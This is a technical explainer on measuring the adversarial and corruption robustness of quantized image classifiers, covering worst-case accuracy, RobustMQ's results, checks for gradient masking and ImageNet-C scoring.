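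Rounding can absorb an attack's change to an activation or amplify it, but the gradient estimated with this approximation reflects neither effect because it replaces the rounding steps with a smooth slope. For example, DoReFa's 2-bit grid for activations has the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an activation of 0.45 rounds to 1/3. If the attack raises it to 0.48, it still rounds to 1/3 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 0.51, it rounds to 2/3, and a change of 0.06 becomes a change of 0.33.

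An entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks trained or altered to resist attacks, shows how much the treatment of flat regions can affect measured accuracy. The network uses MeanSparse, which removes small variations in activations. It scored 44.78 percent under standard AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. Its accuracy fell to 42.25 percent when Auto-PGD used a differentiable substitute in the backward pass for operations that lack useful gradients. The straight-through estimator is the same kind of substitute.

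A tester who has only the finished device can train a copy of its network and attack the copy. Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to an 8-bit network and used its outputs to train a floating-point ResNet50 that agreed with it on roughly five images in six. They computed FGSM and PGD attacks on the copy with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and transferred the images to the device. Its accuracy fell 47.30 points, from 85.30 to 38.00 percent. The best attack that used the device's confidence scores directly lowered accuracy by 19.70 points. Against full-precision networks, their method did worse than existing attacks. They conclude that some of the apparent robustness of quantized networks may come from using unsuitable attacks.

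### Worst-case adversarial accuracy

Different attacks succeed on different images, so the lowest score from any single attack can still be too high. Worst-case adversarial accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the set:

worst-case accuracy = images correct under every attack / all images

Here are five invented images and three attacks:

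| Image | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Square Attack | Every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The network classifies two images correctly under PGD and two under Square Attack, but only image 1 under both. The worst-case accuracy is therefore 20 percent, half the accuracy under either attack alone.

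Tang and colleagues divide by the number of images the network classified correctly before the attack, which gives 25 percent. Xiao and colleagues divide by the total number of images. Scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, and the difference is largest for networks with low clean accuracy.

The worst-case score is an upper bound on the share of images that the network would classify correctly under every change within the budget, because a stronger attack might fool the network on more images. Both teams call the score a lower bound on robustness, but it is a lower bound only on accuracy under each individual attack in the set.

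### What RobustMQ found

RobustMQ combines FGSM and AutoAttack, both in the ℓ∞ norm, with three versions of PGD, one for each norm. The results for ResNet18 quantized to 2 bits with LSQ depend heavily on which attacks count:

| Small-budget test | Baseline (%) | LSQ, 2-bit (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.06 | 65.97 | −5.09 |
| FGSM | 26.36 | 46.85 | +20.49 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 13.96 | 33.01 | +19.05 |
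| All attacks combined | 1.30 | 3.73 | +2.43 |

The quantized network leads the baseline by more than 20 percentage points under FGSM, but by less than 2.5 under all the attacks together (the worst case). Part of this drop is unavoidable, since two scores below 4 percent cannot be 20 points apart. Relative to the baseline, the quantized network's advantage grows, from 1.8 times the baseline's score under FGSM to 2.4 times under PGD and 2.9 times in the worst case. On 50,000 images, the worst-case scores correspond to about 1,865 correct answers for the quantized network and 650 for the baseline. That gap is too large to come from the choice of images, but both networks fail on more than 96 percent of them.

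The worst-case relative accuracy drop is 94.3 percent for the 2-bit network and 98.2 percent for the baseline. By this measure too, neither network would be safe against an attacker who could deliver these changes.

PGD also missed many vulnerable images. Of the images that the 2-bit network classified correctly under ℓ∞ PGD, 89 percent were misclassified under at least one of the other attacks. The baseline figure is 91 percent, so PGD's weakness here is not specific to quantized networks. Two of the other attacks use different norms, and the combined score does not show how many of the errors AutoAttack caused by itself.

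For each converged network, the next table lists accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD followed by worst-case accuracy, both as percentages at the small budget.

| Architecture | Method | 2-bit | 4-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | DoReFa | 26.61 / 5.55 | 19.39 / 2.86 | 13.57 / 1.11 | 13.03 / 1.49 | 13.96 / 1.30 |
| ResNet18 | PACT | NC | 25.06 / 4.03 | 17.12 / 1.94 | 13.09 / 1.50 | 13.96 / 1.30 |
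| ResNet18 | LSQ | 33.01 / 3.73 | 21.27 / 1.78 | 17.54 / 1.49 | 16.21 / 1.36 | 13.96 / 1.30 |
| ResNet50 | DoReFa | NC | 42.07 / 12.66 | 30.25 / 5.83 | 28.04 / 6.12 | 25.28 / 3.01 |
| ResNet50 | PACT | NC | 44.30 / 13.71 | 33.10 / 7.78 | 27.84 / 6.21 | 25.28 / 3.01 |
| ResNet50 | LSQ | 48.25 / 11.12 | 37.78 / 7.22 | 30.90 / 4.38 | 27.99 / 3.48 | 25.28 / 3.01 |
| RegNetX600M | DoReFa | NC | 26.27 / 2.74 | 17.38 / 0.98 | 14.85 / 1.34 | 13.15 / 0.83 |
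| RegNetX600M | PACT | NC | 34.82 / 6.21 | 20.91 / 1.91 | 14.85 / 1.37 | 13.15 / 0.83 |
| RegNetX600M | LSQ | NC | 27.89 / 2.05 | 20.83 / 1.29 | 18.48 / 1.11 | 13.15 / 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | PACT | NC | 36.06 / 6.73 | 15.68 / 1.03 | 12.29 / 0.79 | 8.80 / 0.32 |
| MobileNetV2 | LSQ | NC | 38.84 / 5.39 | 26.46 / 2.31 | 20.41 / 1.28 | 8.80 / 0.32 |

Networks with fewer bits usually score higher, though not in every row. The eleven 4-bit networks lead the baselines by an average of 13.6 points under FGSM, 16.3 under PGD and 4.5 in the worst case. At 8 bits, the lead is about 3 points under either single attack and 0.9 in the worst case. Combining attacks consistently reduces the lead in points, but moving from FGSM to PGD does not. RobustMQ has no matched controls, so the further training may account for some of the lead at any bit-width.

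The choice of attacks also changes which quantization method looks best. At 2 bits on ResNet18, LSQ beats DoReFa by 6.4 points under PGD but trails it by 1.8 points in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues report that LSQ does well under FGSM and PGD but is more vulnerable to AutoAttack.

Their ranking of architectures is less well supported. They write that MobileNetV2 is the most robust to attack, followed by RegNetX600M and then the ResNets. In their worst-case figures, the baselines are in the reverse order, with ResNet50 at 3.01 percent and MobileNetV2 at 0.32. The 4-bit PACT versions follow the stated order only if ResNet50 is left out, since it scores 13.71 percent against 6.73 for MobileNetV2. The tables do support their conclusion that ResNet50 is more robust than the smaller ResNet18.

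### When every network scores zero

Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy fell almost to zero at the middle and large budgets, under individual attacks as well as in the worst case. This is a floor effect, meaning the test is so hard that networks that differ in robustness all score about the same.

Small differences between networks are also unreliable when accuracy is close to zero. Suppose one network classifies 10 of 50,000 attacked images correctly and another classifies 20. The second score is double the first, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The perturbation budget can also be too small. Every network then stays close to its clean accuracy, and the ranking is mostly the same as on clean images.

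An attack strong enough to push every network's accuracy close to zero can hide real differences between them. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that quantized networks with no special defense could not resist attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. At 1/255, however, reducing activations from full precision to 2 bits improved robustness under 20-step PGD by 33.47 percent. Testing only at 8/255 would have missed this difference, whatever its cause.

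One remedy is to try a range of budgets on the floating-point baseline first and keep several at which it retains, say, between a fifth and four fifths of its clean accuracy. At RobustMQ's small budget, the ResNet18 baseline stays within this range under FGSM but falls to 1.30 percent under the combined attacks. A useful worst-case comparison of these networks would need even smaller budgets, such as an eighth or a quarter of a brightness step. The tester should fix the budgets before seeing the quantized results and use the same ones for every network.

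Another remedy is to search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several of these minimum-norm attacks into one evaluation. Suppose the smallest successful changes on five images are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 brightness steps for one network, and 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.9 for another, where 0 means the network misclassified the unmodified image. Both networks have 40 percent accuracy under changes of up to half a step and zero under changes of up to two steps, but the median change needed is 0.3 steps for the first and 0.4 for the second. A better search might find smaller changes, so these distances may be overestimates.

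### Adversarially trained networks

A benchmark can also avoid a floor effect by including networks that are hard to attack. Adversarial training creates attacked images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for such networks from RobustBench on 1,000 ImageNet images. At an attack budget of 4/255, eight times RobustMQ's small budget, eleven of them scored between 38.8 and 53.6 percent under AutoAttack. One of the eleven, a vision transformer with 22.8 million parameters (slightly fewer than a ResNet50), scored 73.4 percent on clean images and 49.5 percent under AutoAttack.

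For these eleven networks, accuracy was only 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. In RobustMQ, the accuracy of the 2-bit LSQ ResNet18 was 29 points lower under the combined attacks than under ℓ∞ PGD. The attacks and budgets differ, but a gap this large is a reason to check for gradient masking.

Few researchers have trained quantized networks on attacked ImageNet images, partly because it takes so long. According to Tao and Wong, training on attacked images usually takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Their method, ODG-Q, saves time by reusing the changes it computed for earlier batches of images and adding a new one-step change to them. It also penalizes the network if its internal features differ between clean and attacked images. Training a 4-bit ResNet-18 took 42.7 hours with ODG-Q, compared with 38.4 hours without the defense.

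The results below are for ordinary training and for one version of ODG-Q. Each pair gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at budgets of one and two brightness steps.

| ResNet-18 | Clean (%) | White-box PGD (%) | Black-box PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, ordinary | 69.9 | 40.5 / 17.5 | 61.8 / 55.3 |
| 4-bit, ODG-Q | 69.9 | 43.8 / 21.3 | 63.2 / 58.1 |
| 1-bit, ordinary | 48.9 | 41.3 / 37.2 | 34.6 / 26.7 |
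| 1-bit, ODG-Q | 47.3 | 44.2 / 41.9 | 36.1 / 27.7 |

At 4 bits, the method adds 3 to 4 points under white-box attack without reducing clean accuracy, and it helps a little against black-box attack. This modest gain is plausible, but the 1-bit results are harder to believe. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who does not, yet black-box PGD does more damage to both 1-bit networks. The white-box attack must therefore have missed stronger perturbations that were available to it, so the white-box scores of 41.9 and 44.2 percent are too high. Tao and Wong did not run AutoAttack, whose gradient-free part might have exposed the problem.

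Their figures also show why PGD scores from separate studies can't be compared directly. The ordinary 4-bit ResNet-18 keeps 40.5 percent accuracy at one brightness step, while RobustMQ's three 4-bit versions keep 19 to 25 percent at half a step. A larger budget should lower accuracy, so the reversal must come from differences in the networks, the attack or the way the two teams measure the budget.

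When a network has been adversarially trained, the tester checks whether rounding preserves its existing robustness, rather than whether rounding creates robustness as with ordinary networks, and the answer may be less favorable. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* found that both clean accuracy and robustness at 8/255 fell as the bit-width of adversarially trained networks decreased. With a recipe that instead transferred robustness from an already trained network, a 6-bit version was 2.07 percent more robust than its full-precision counterpart, with a slight decline at lower bit-widths. These are not ImageNet scores, but they show a pattern to look for on ImageNet.

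A practical benchmark could take a robust floating-point network from RobustBench, quantize it after training, and use the original as the control. Quantization-aware training would also require choosing between clean and adversarial training images. Fine-tuning on clean images alone might remove some of the robustness, and the tester could easily mistake this loss for an effect of rounding.

### The current standard on ImageNet

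RobustBench remains the main reference in 2026, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. Its ImageNet track uses the ℓ∞ norm with a budget of 4/255 and had 30 networks when *VanillaBench* (2026) surveyed it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) says the evaluations use a fixed subset of 5,000 images. At 45 percent accuracy, a sample of that size has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.4 points. With 1,000 images, the margin is about 3 points, which is too wide to detect the small differences between most 8-bit networks and their baselines.

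*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) summarizes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Auto-PGD was among the four attacks that consistently did best, though it took more computation than one attack that performed similarly. AttackBench also found large differences between software libraries, so a report on a quantized network should name the attack, the library and its version, the number of steps, and any restarts.

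AutoAttack is not sufficient for every network, so RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks, designed for a particular network, to find the lowest accuracy that any reliable attack has achieved. It generally excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimization loop while classifying, because these often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. Rounded activations also make gradient-based attacks harder, so the standard AutoAttack run needs a working substitute gradient on a quantized network, and the tester should also try attacks adapted to the rounding.

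## Checking whether the attack has failed

A network may keep its accuracy under attack because few changes within the perturbation budget would fool it, or because the attack follows useless gradients and misses changes that would work, a problem known as gradient masking. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right from the accuracy score alone.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a machine learning conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the perturbation budgets for which the developers had claimed robustness. Quantization can also mask a network's gradients, though most people who quantize a network don't intend it as a defense.

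### How quantization masks gradients

Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its derivative there is zero, and an attack that used exact derivatives would have no direction to follow. The tester would record an accuracy close to that on clean images. Only rounded activations cause this problem. The attack holds the weights fixed, so a network with rounded weights and unrounded activations still has usable exact derivatives with respect to the pixels.

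The straight-through estimator supplies a usable gradient, but it matches the effect of rounding less closely as the number of bits falls. Suppose an attack raises an activation by 0.02 on DoReFa's grid from 0 to 1. At 8 bits, the grid points are 0.004 apart, so the rounded value rises by five or six steps, or about 0.02. At 2 bits, they are 0.33 apart. If activations are spread evenly, about 94 percent of the rounded values do not change and the rest rise by 0.33. *StableQAT* (2026) attributes biased and unstable updates during training to the same mismatch and describes it as most harmful at very low bit-widths.

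Very confident outputs can also make the gradient vanish, with or without rounded activations. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, the loss is almost 0 and small changes to the image barely affect it.

Take a network with two classes, of which the first is correct, and logits z₁ = 120 and z₂ = 0. Multiply both by a positive number β, which is 1 in normal use. The probability of the wrong class is:

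p₂ = e^(βz₂) / (e^(βz₁) + e^(βz₂))

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is −βp₂ with respect to z₁ and +βp₂ with respect to z₂. The attack multiplies these two numbers by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, so the gradient is zero if both numbers are zero.

| β | Scaled logits | p₂ | Size of the derivative, βp₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 and 0 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³, stored as 0 | 0 |
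| 0.1 | 12 and 0 | 0.000006 | 0.0000006 |
| 0.02 | 2.4 and 0 | 0.083 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 and 0 | 0.47 | 0.0005 |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating point is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so at β = 1 the computer stores p₂ as zero and the attack stops. At β = 0.02 the gradient is no longer zero. The first logit is still larger, so the predicted class doesn't change, and any image that fools the scaled network also fools the original. Making β too small shrinks the gradient again, as the last row shows.

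FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient can work as well as a large one if no part of it is rounded to zero. With logits of 40 for the correct class and 0 for the wrong one, the computer rounds p₁ to 1, so the derivative for the correct class becomes zero while the derivative for the wrong class remains about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The attack then changes the pixels to raise the wrong class's logit, without taking the correct class's logit into account. With more than two classes, scaling the logits also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class, which changes the direction in which it moves the pixels.

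### Gupta and Ajanthan's experiments

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) tested this explanation on binary networks, the extreme case of quantization, in which each weight is −1 or 1. Some networks also had 1-bit activations. The experiments used ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, PGD took 20 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

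The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies for two architectures. With 20 random starts, an image counts as correct only if the attack fails from every start. "Scaled PGD" is PGD with the logits multiplied by a suitable β.

| Network | Clean (%) | PGD, 1 start (%) | PGD, 20 starts (%) | Square Attack (%) | Scaled PGD, 1 start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
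| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 21.45 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 1.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 16.67 | 0.01 |

Under ordinary PGD, the fully binary VGG-16 looked very robust, with 78 percent accuracy compared with practically zero for the 32-bit version. Scaling the logits reduced its accuracy to 0.01 percent. Across all five architectures with 1-bit weights, scaling reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 9–47 percent to zero. On CIFAR-100, with half the budget and 10 steps, it reduced accuracy from 1.4–25.7 percent to at most 2.73 percent.

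The networks with 1-bit weights have unrounded activations, so rounding can't have broken the gradient with respect to the pixels. That leaves the size of the outputs as the likely cause. In the ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights, a measure of how strongly the logits respond to the pixels averaged 35, compared with 8 in the 32-bit network. Gupta and Ajanthan also measured the length of the gradient's sign vector, which depends only on how many entries are nonzero. Over 500 correctly classified images, it averaged 43.9 out of a possible 55. If each gradient was either zero everywhere or nowhere, about one image in five had a zero gradient, which gave the attack no direction to follow. After scaling, the length was at its maximum.

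The fully binary ResNet-18 had a sign vector of full length before scaling, yet scaling lowered its accuracy under attack from 8.57 to 0.03 percent. A nonzero gradient can therefore still guide the attack poorly. The severity of masking also depends heavily on the architecture, since ordinary PGD left the fully binary ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with less than 1 percent accuracy.

Gupta and Ajanthan chose β in two ways. The first divides the logits by the average strength of their response to the pixels, then keeps the probability of the correct class from being too close to 1. The second searches for the β at which the gradient changes fastest as the image changes. Both need little extra computing. A fixed β of 0.1 did not work as well, and it weakened PGD against an adversarially trained 32-bit ResNet-18, whose accuracy under attack was 61.27 percent instead of 48.73 percent.

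Adversarial training removed most of the difference between the results of ordinary and scaled PGD. It also reversed the ranking of the binary and floating-point networks. Under the strongest attack tried on each network, the adversarially trained 32-bit ResNet-18 kept 47.17 percent accuracy, while three versions with 1-bit weights kept 39 to 42 percent. Gupta and Ajanthan conclude that binary networks give a false impression of robustness because signals pass through them poorly, and that nearly all of this apparent robustness disappears when the attack corrects for the poor signal flow.

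### What carries over to ImageNet at 2 to 8 bits

These experiments do not show that RobustMQ's networks mask gradients. The researchers suspect the explanation extends to networks with more bits, but they tested only binary ones. They also found no masking on ImageNet, where ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep the first and last layers in floating point and multiply each layer's output by a scale, which probably keeps the logits in a normal range. DoReFa, PACT and LSQ also rescale their integers and usually keep the first and last layers at higher precision, so extreme logits are less likely in RobustMQ's networks.

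Fooling the network on every image is weak evidence that an attack works properly if it was allowed to change the pixels a lot, since even an attack with poor gradients may then succeed. Tao and Wong attacked 1-bit ImageNet networks with changes of only one or two brightness steps. Those networks did show gradient masking, because adversarial images computed on another network fooled them more often than direct PGD did.

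The best recent evidence at 8 bits comes from outside image classification. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked small convolutional networks that classify brain recordings. One of them, EEGNet, kept 22.83 percent accuracy under PGD at 32 bits, 22.57 percent after post-training quantization and 22.52 percent after quantization-aware training. The gradients of the 8-bit versions pointed in almost the same direction as the original's, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means identical directions). Rehman and Shafique also ran the post-training quantized version on a small computer that used 8-bit arithmetic where it could, and about 98 percent of its predictions under attack matched those from the simulation.

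Masking is thus well documented at 1 bit and looks unlikely at 8 bits. Neither set of experiments establishes whether it occurs at 2 and 4 bits, where RobustMQ reports its largest gains in adversarial accuracy, so a tester has to check for it there.

### The checks in order

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because the attacks' designers tuned them on other networks. The tester should ask why the network being tested might make an attack fail, then try to fix the attack.

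*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns common failures into six automatic tests, two of which run on a small sample of images before the full attack. One flags any image whose gradient is zero or produces an error when computed. The other makes 100 tiny random changes to an image and flags it if the loss varies by 10 percent or more on average, because the gradient at a single point is then a poor guide to how the loss behaves nearby. Averaging the gradient over many nearby points can help.

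The tester increases the number of steps, tries several step sizes and repeats the attack from new random starts until accuracy stops falling. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defense with a claimed accuracy of 48 percent. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26 percent, 250 steps reduced it to 10 percent, and three repeats reduced it to 7 percent. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves back toward the original then reduced it to zero.

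If accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps, the earlier score was too high. If it levels off, the attack has either found nearly all the adversarial examples or become stuck. Rehman and Shafique got the same accuracy from 10, 20 and 50 steps in a pilot test, and their other checks suggest that the attack was working. Gupta and Ajanthan's PGD also stopped improving with more steps, but scaled PGD could fool the same networks almost every time. Single-step FGSM should never do better than a well-tuned iterative attack, so lower accuracy under FGSM than under PGD also suggests that PGD is stuck.

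A bug in the attack code can be mistaken for a search that got stuck. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last image it had tried, even when an earlier one had fooled the network. In one published evaluation, this bug discarded a successful attack for 23 percent of the images. The tester should keep the best image from the whole run.

A tester can check an attack by raising its budget, the limit on how much it may change an image. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy must reach zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing. If it reaches zero, the attack works at large budgets but may still miss small changes that would fool the network. Gupta and Ajanthan's networks passed this check despite their masked gradients, a result they attribute to PGD's random starting point.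 Near-zero accuracy is the desired result in this check, though it makes large budgets useless for ranking networks.

Gradient-free attacks include Square Attack and attacks that estimate the gradient by finite differences. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes the second kind, which changes the image slightly in random directions and measures the effect on the loss. These changes can move activations across rounding jumps, which aren't reflected in the exact derivative.

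If a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where PGD failed, PGD was missing adversarial examples. Square Attack cut the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights above to 0.41 percent, compared with 26.98 percent under PGD, which exposes the gradient masking. But it left the fully binary version with 21.45 percent accuracy, more than PGD did, although almost none of that network's robustness was real. Searching without a gradient is hard, so a failed gradient-free attack proves little. RobustBench attaches a warning to a network when Square Attack beats AutoAttack's gradient-based parts, and the absence of that warning proves little for the same reason.

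Some developers leave out gradient-free attacks because they claim robustness only to gradient-based ones. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, a 2024 critique of a defense called Sabre, includes a reply that makes this argument. The restriction makes little sense for a white-box test, because an attacker who has the weights can also query the network without using gradients.

**Attacks from the floating-point network.** Images attacked on the unquantized network are no substitute for a direct attack on the quantized one, but they are a useful check on it. Rehman and Shafique compare the two attacks using a ratio they call transfer efficiency:

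transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value above 1 strongly suggests masking, because the direct attack should do at least as much damage as the transferred one. Their 8-bit EEGNet with quantization-aware training scored 0.995, so transferred attacks did almost as much damage as direct ones. Applying the formula to Tao and Wong's ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, with a perturbation of one brightness step, gives 0.28 at 4 bits and 1.88 at 1 bit. However, the transferred images may not have come from a matching floating-point network.

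A low value does not rule out masking, since the two networks may have different weaknesses. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes transfer attacks as one way to get past masking in heavily quantized networks, because a full-precision network's smooth gradients approximate the quantized network's general direction. The quality of this approximation evidently varies. In one case that Pintor and colleagues re-examined, transferred attacks left a network with between 51 and 74 percent accuracy, while a direct attack with a repaired gradient reduced it to about 1 percent.

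**Other gradient estimators.** The last check changes how the attack computes its gradient. The straight-through estimator treats the derivative of rounding as 1. The tester can instead use the derivative of a smooth curve that approximates the rounding function, or let some gradient through where clipping would set it to zero. Athalye and colleagues call the general technique backward pass differentiable approximation and treat the straight-through estimator as a special case. The network must still round when it computes its output, because the attack was many times weaker or failed completely when they used the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes. Even a good substitute gives a slightly wrong gradient at each step, so the attack often needs more steps.

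The tester should also vary the loss function, trying cross-entropy, a loss based on differences between logits, and scaled logits. Pintor and colleagues tested a defense that produces extremely confident outputs, much like the binary networks. Auto-PGD left its accuracy at 99 percent with cross-entropy but reduced it to zero with the logit-difference loss. On another defense, cross-entropy worked better, leaving 3 percent accuracy compared with 68 percent for the logit-difference loss.

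If a new estimator or loss lowers accuracy, the lower figure replaces the old one. If the checks reveal no problem, the score is more credible but still only an upper bound. Pintor and colleagues note that their indicators detect known failures, and that a stronger attack may exist. The checks can be run on a subset of the images. Pintor and colleagues used 100 per network, but a benchmark that reports small differences needs many more for its final scores.

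### Applying the checks to RobustMQ

RobustMQ passes two of the checks. PGD left lower accuracy than FGSM on every network for which Xiao and colleagues report results, and accuracy fell almost to zero at the middle and large budgets. Their worst-case score also includes AutoAttack, which contains Square Attack, so the score does not depend entirely on estimated gradients. It is therefore much better evidence than the FGSM or PGD scores.

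LSQ's changing rank is a warning sign. There are 13 combinations of architecture and bit-width at which at least two quantization methods converged. Ranking the methods within each combination gives these counts for LSQ:

| Small-budget test | LSQ ranked first | LSQ ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 7 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| All attacks combined | 2 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

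The two remaining first places are for MobileNetV2 at 6 and 8 bits, where PACT is the only competitor. Some of the worst-case differences are tiny, but others are larger. On ResNet50 at 8 bits, for example, the three methods are practically tied under PGD, at 27.84 to 28.04 percent, but in the worst case LSQ falls to 3.48 percent, DoReFa to 6.12 percent and PACT to 6.21 percent.

Of the images that LSQ's 8-bit ResNet50 classified correctly under PGD, 12 percent were still classified correctly under all the other attacks. The rate is the same for the floating-point baseline, which has no rounding to mask its gradients, so PGD may not have had particular trouble with LSQ's gradients. DoReFa and PACT are the unusual cases, at 22 percent each. They may be more robust, or they may be harder for AutoAttack's gradient-based parts, in which case their worst-case scores are too high. The combined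 score also includes PGD in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and LSQ may be weaker against those.

Separate scores for each part of AutoAttack would narrow down the cause. If Auto-PGD with cross-entropy accounts for most of LSQ's lost accuracy, the original PGD probably had too few steps or a poor step size. If the targeted version, which uses a logit-based loss, accounts for most of it, overconfident outputs are the likelier cause. If Square Attack finds many images that the gradient-based attacks missed, the estimated gradients are misleading.

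The paper does not report these separate scores. It also does not report how accuracy changes with more PGD steps or restarts, with attacks transferred from the floating-point baselines, or with a different gradient estimator or scaled logits. It does not specify how the attacks computed a derivative through the rounded activations.

Better attacks could only lower the worst-case scores, so they wouldn't overturn the finding that all these networks are easy to fool. The quantized networks' lead over the floating-point baselines, which averages 4.5 points at 4 bits, is less certain. It would shrink if the attacks missed more vulnerable images on the quantized networks than on the baselines.

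## Testing with corrupted images

Corruption tests measure average accuracy under defects that cameras, weather and software produce without any attacker. The corrupted images don't depend on the network being tested, so a tester can run identical files through the floating-point baseline, its quantized versions and the finished device. Gradient masking cannot distort the results because creating the images doesn't use gradients.

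The standard test set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities to the ImageNet validation images, which makes 75 damaged versions of each image and 3.75 million images in total. The corruptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
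| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera moving quickly toward the object) |
| Weather | snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic deformation (small regions stretched or squeezed), pixelation, JPEG compression |

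The mildest corruptions are barely visible, while the most severe make an image almost unrecognizable. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption between images at the same severity, so that each foggy image has a different pattern of fog.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15 corruptions, because the test would then be a poor measure of how the network handles new defects. They supply four others for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and color saturation. Someone choosing clipping ranges or learning rates for a quantized network can use those four and save the main 15 for the final test.

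### How impulse noise and glass blur are made

Impulse noise is a color version of salt-and-pepper noise. It sets a few randomly chosen red, green and blue pixel values to the lowest or highest possible value. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) describes a version that changes each value with probability 1/100. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this would change about 1,500 of the 150,528 values. Usually only one of an affected pixel's three values changes, so bright colored dots appear across the image. Raising the probability makes the corruption more severe.

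Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. The program blurs the image slightly, swaps pixels with randomly chosen nearby ones, and blurs the result again. Colors and large shapes survive, but edges and fine texture break up. At higher severities, the pixels move farther.

### Scoring the results

Mean corruption accuracy is the simplest score. The tester measures accuracy on each of the 75 damaged sets and takes the average.

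Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the errors with those of a reference network. Their reference is AlexNet, an early deep network that misclassifies 43.5 percent of clean images. For corruption c, with E the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is:

CE_c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage, and lower is better. Under impulse noise, for example, RobustMQ's floating-point ResNet18 has an error rate of 80.24 percent and AlexNet, the reference network, has one of 92.3 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives a corruption error of 86.9 percent. Any network can be the reference, but mCE scores are comparable only if they use the same one.

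A network can have a low mCE just because it is accurate on clean images. Relative mCE removes this advantage by subtracting the clean error first:

Relative CE_c = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE improved steadily from AlexNet to the ResNets while relative mCE barely changed. They concluded that the newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mostly because they made fewer errors in general.

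Flip probability measures stability instead of accuracy. ImageNet-P, a companion test set, turns each validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the picture slowly changes, for instance by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of frames on which the predicted class differs from the prediction for the frame before:

FP = P( f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) )

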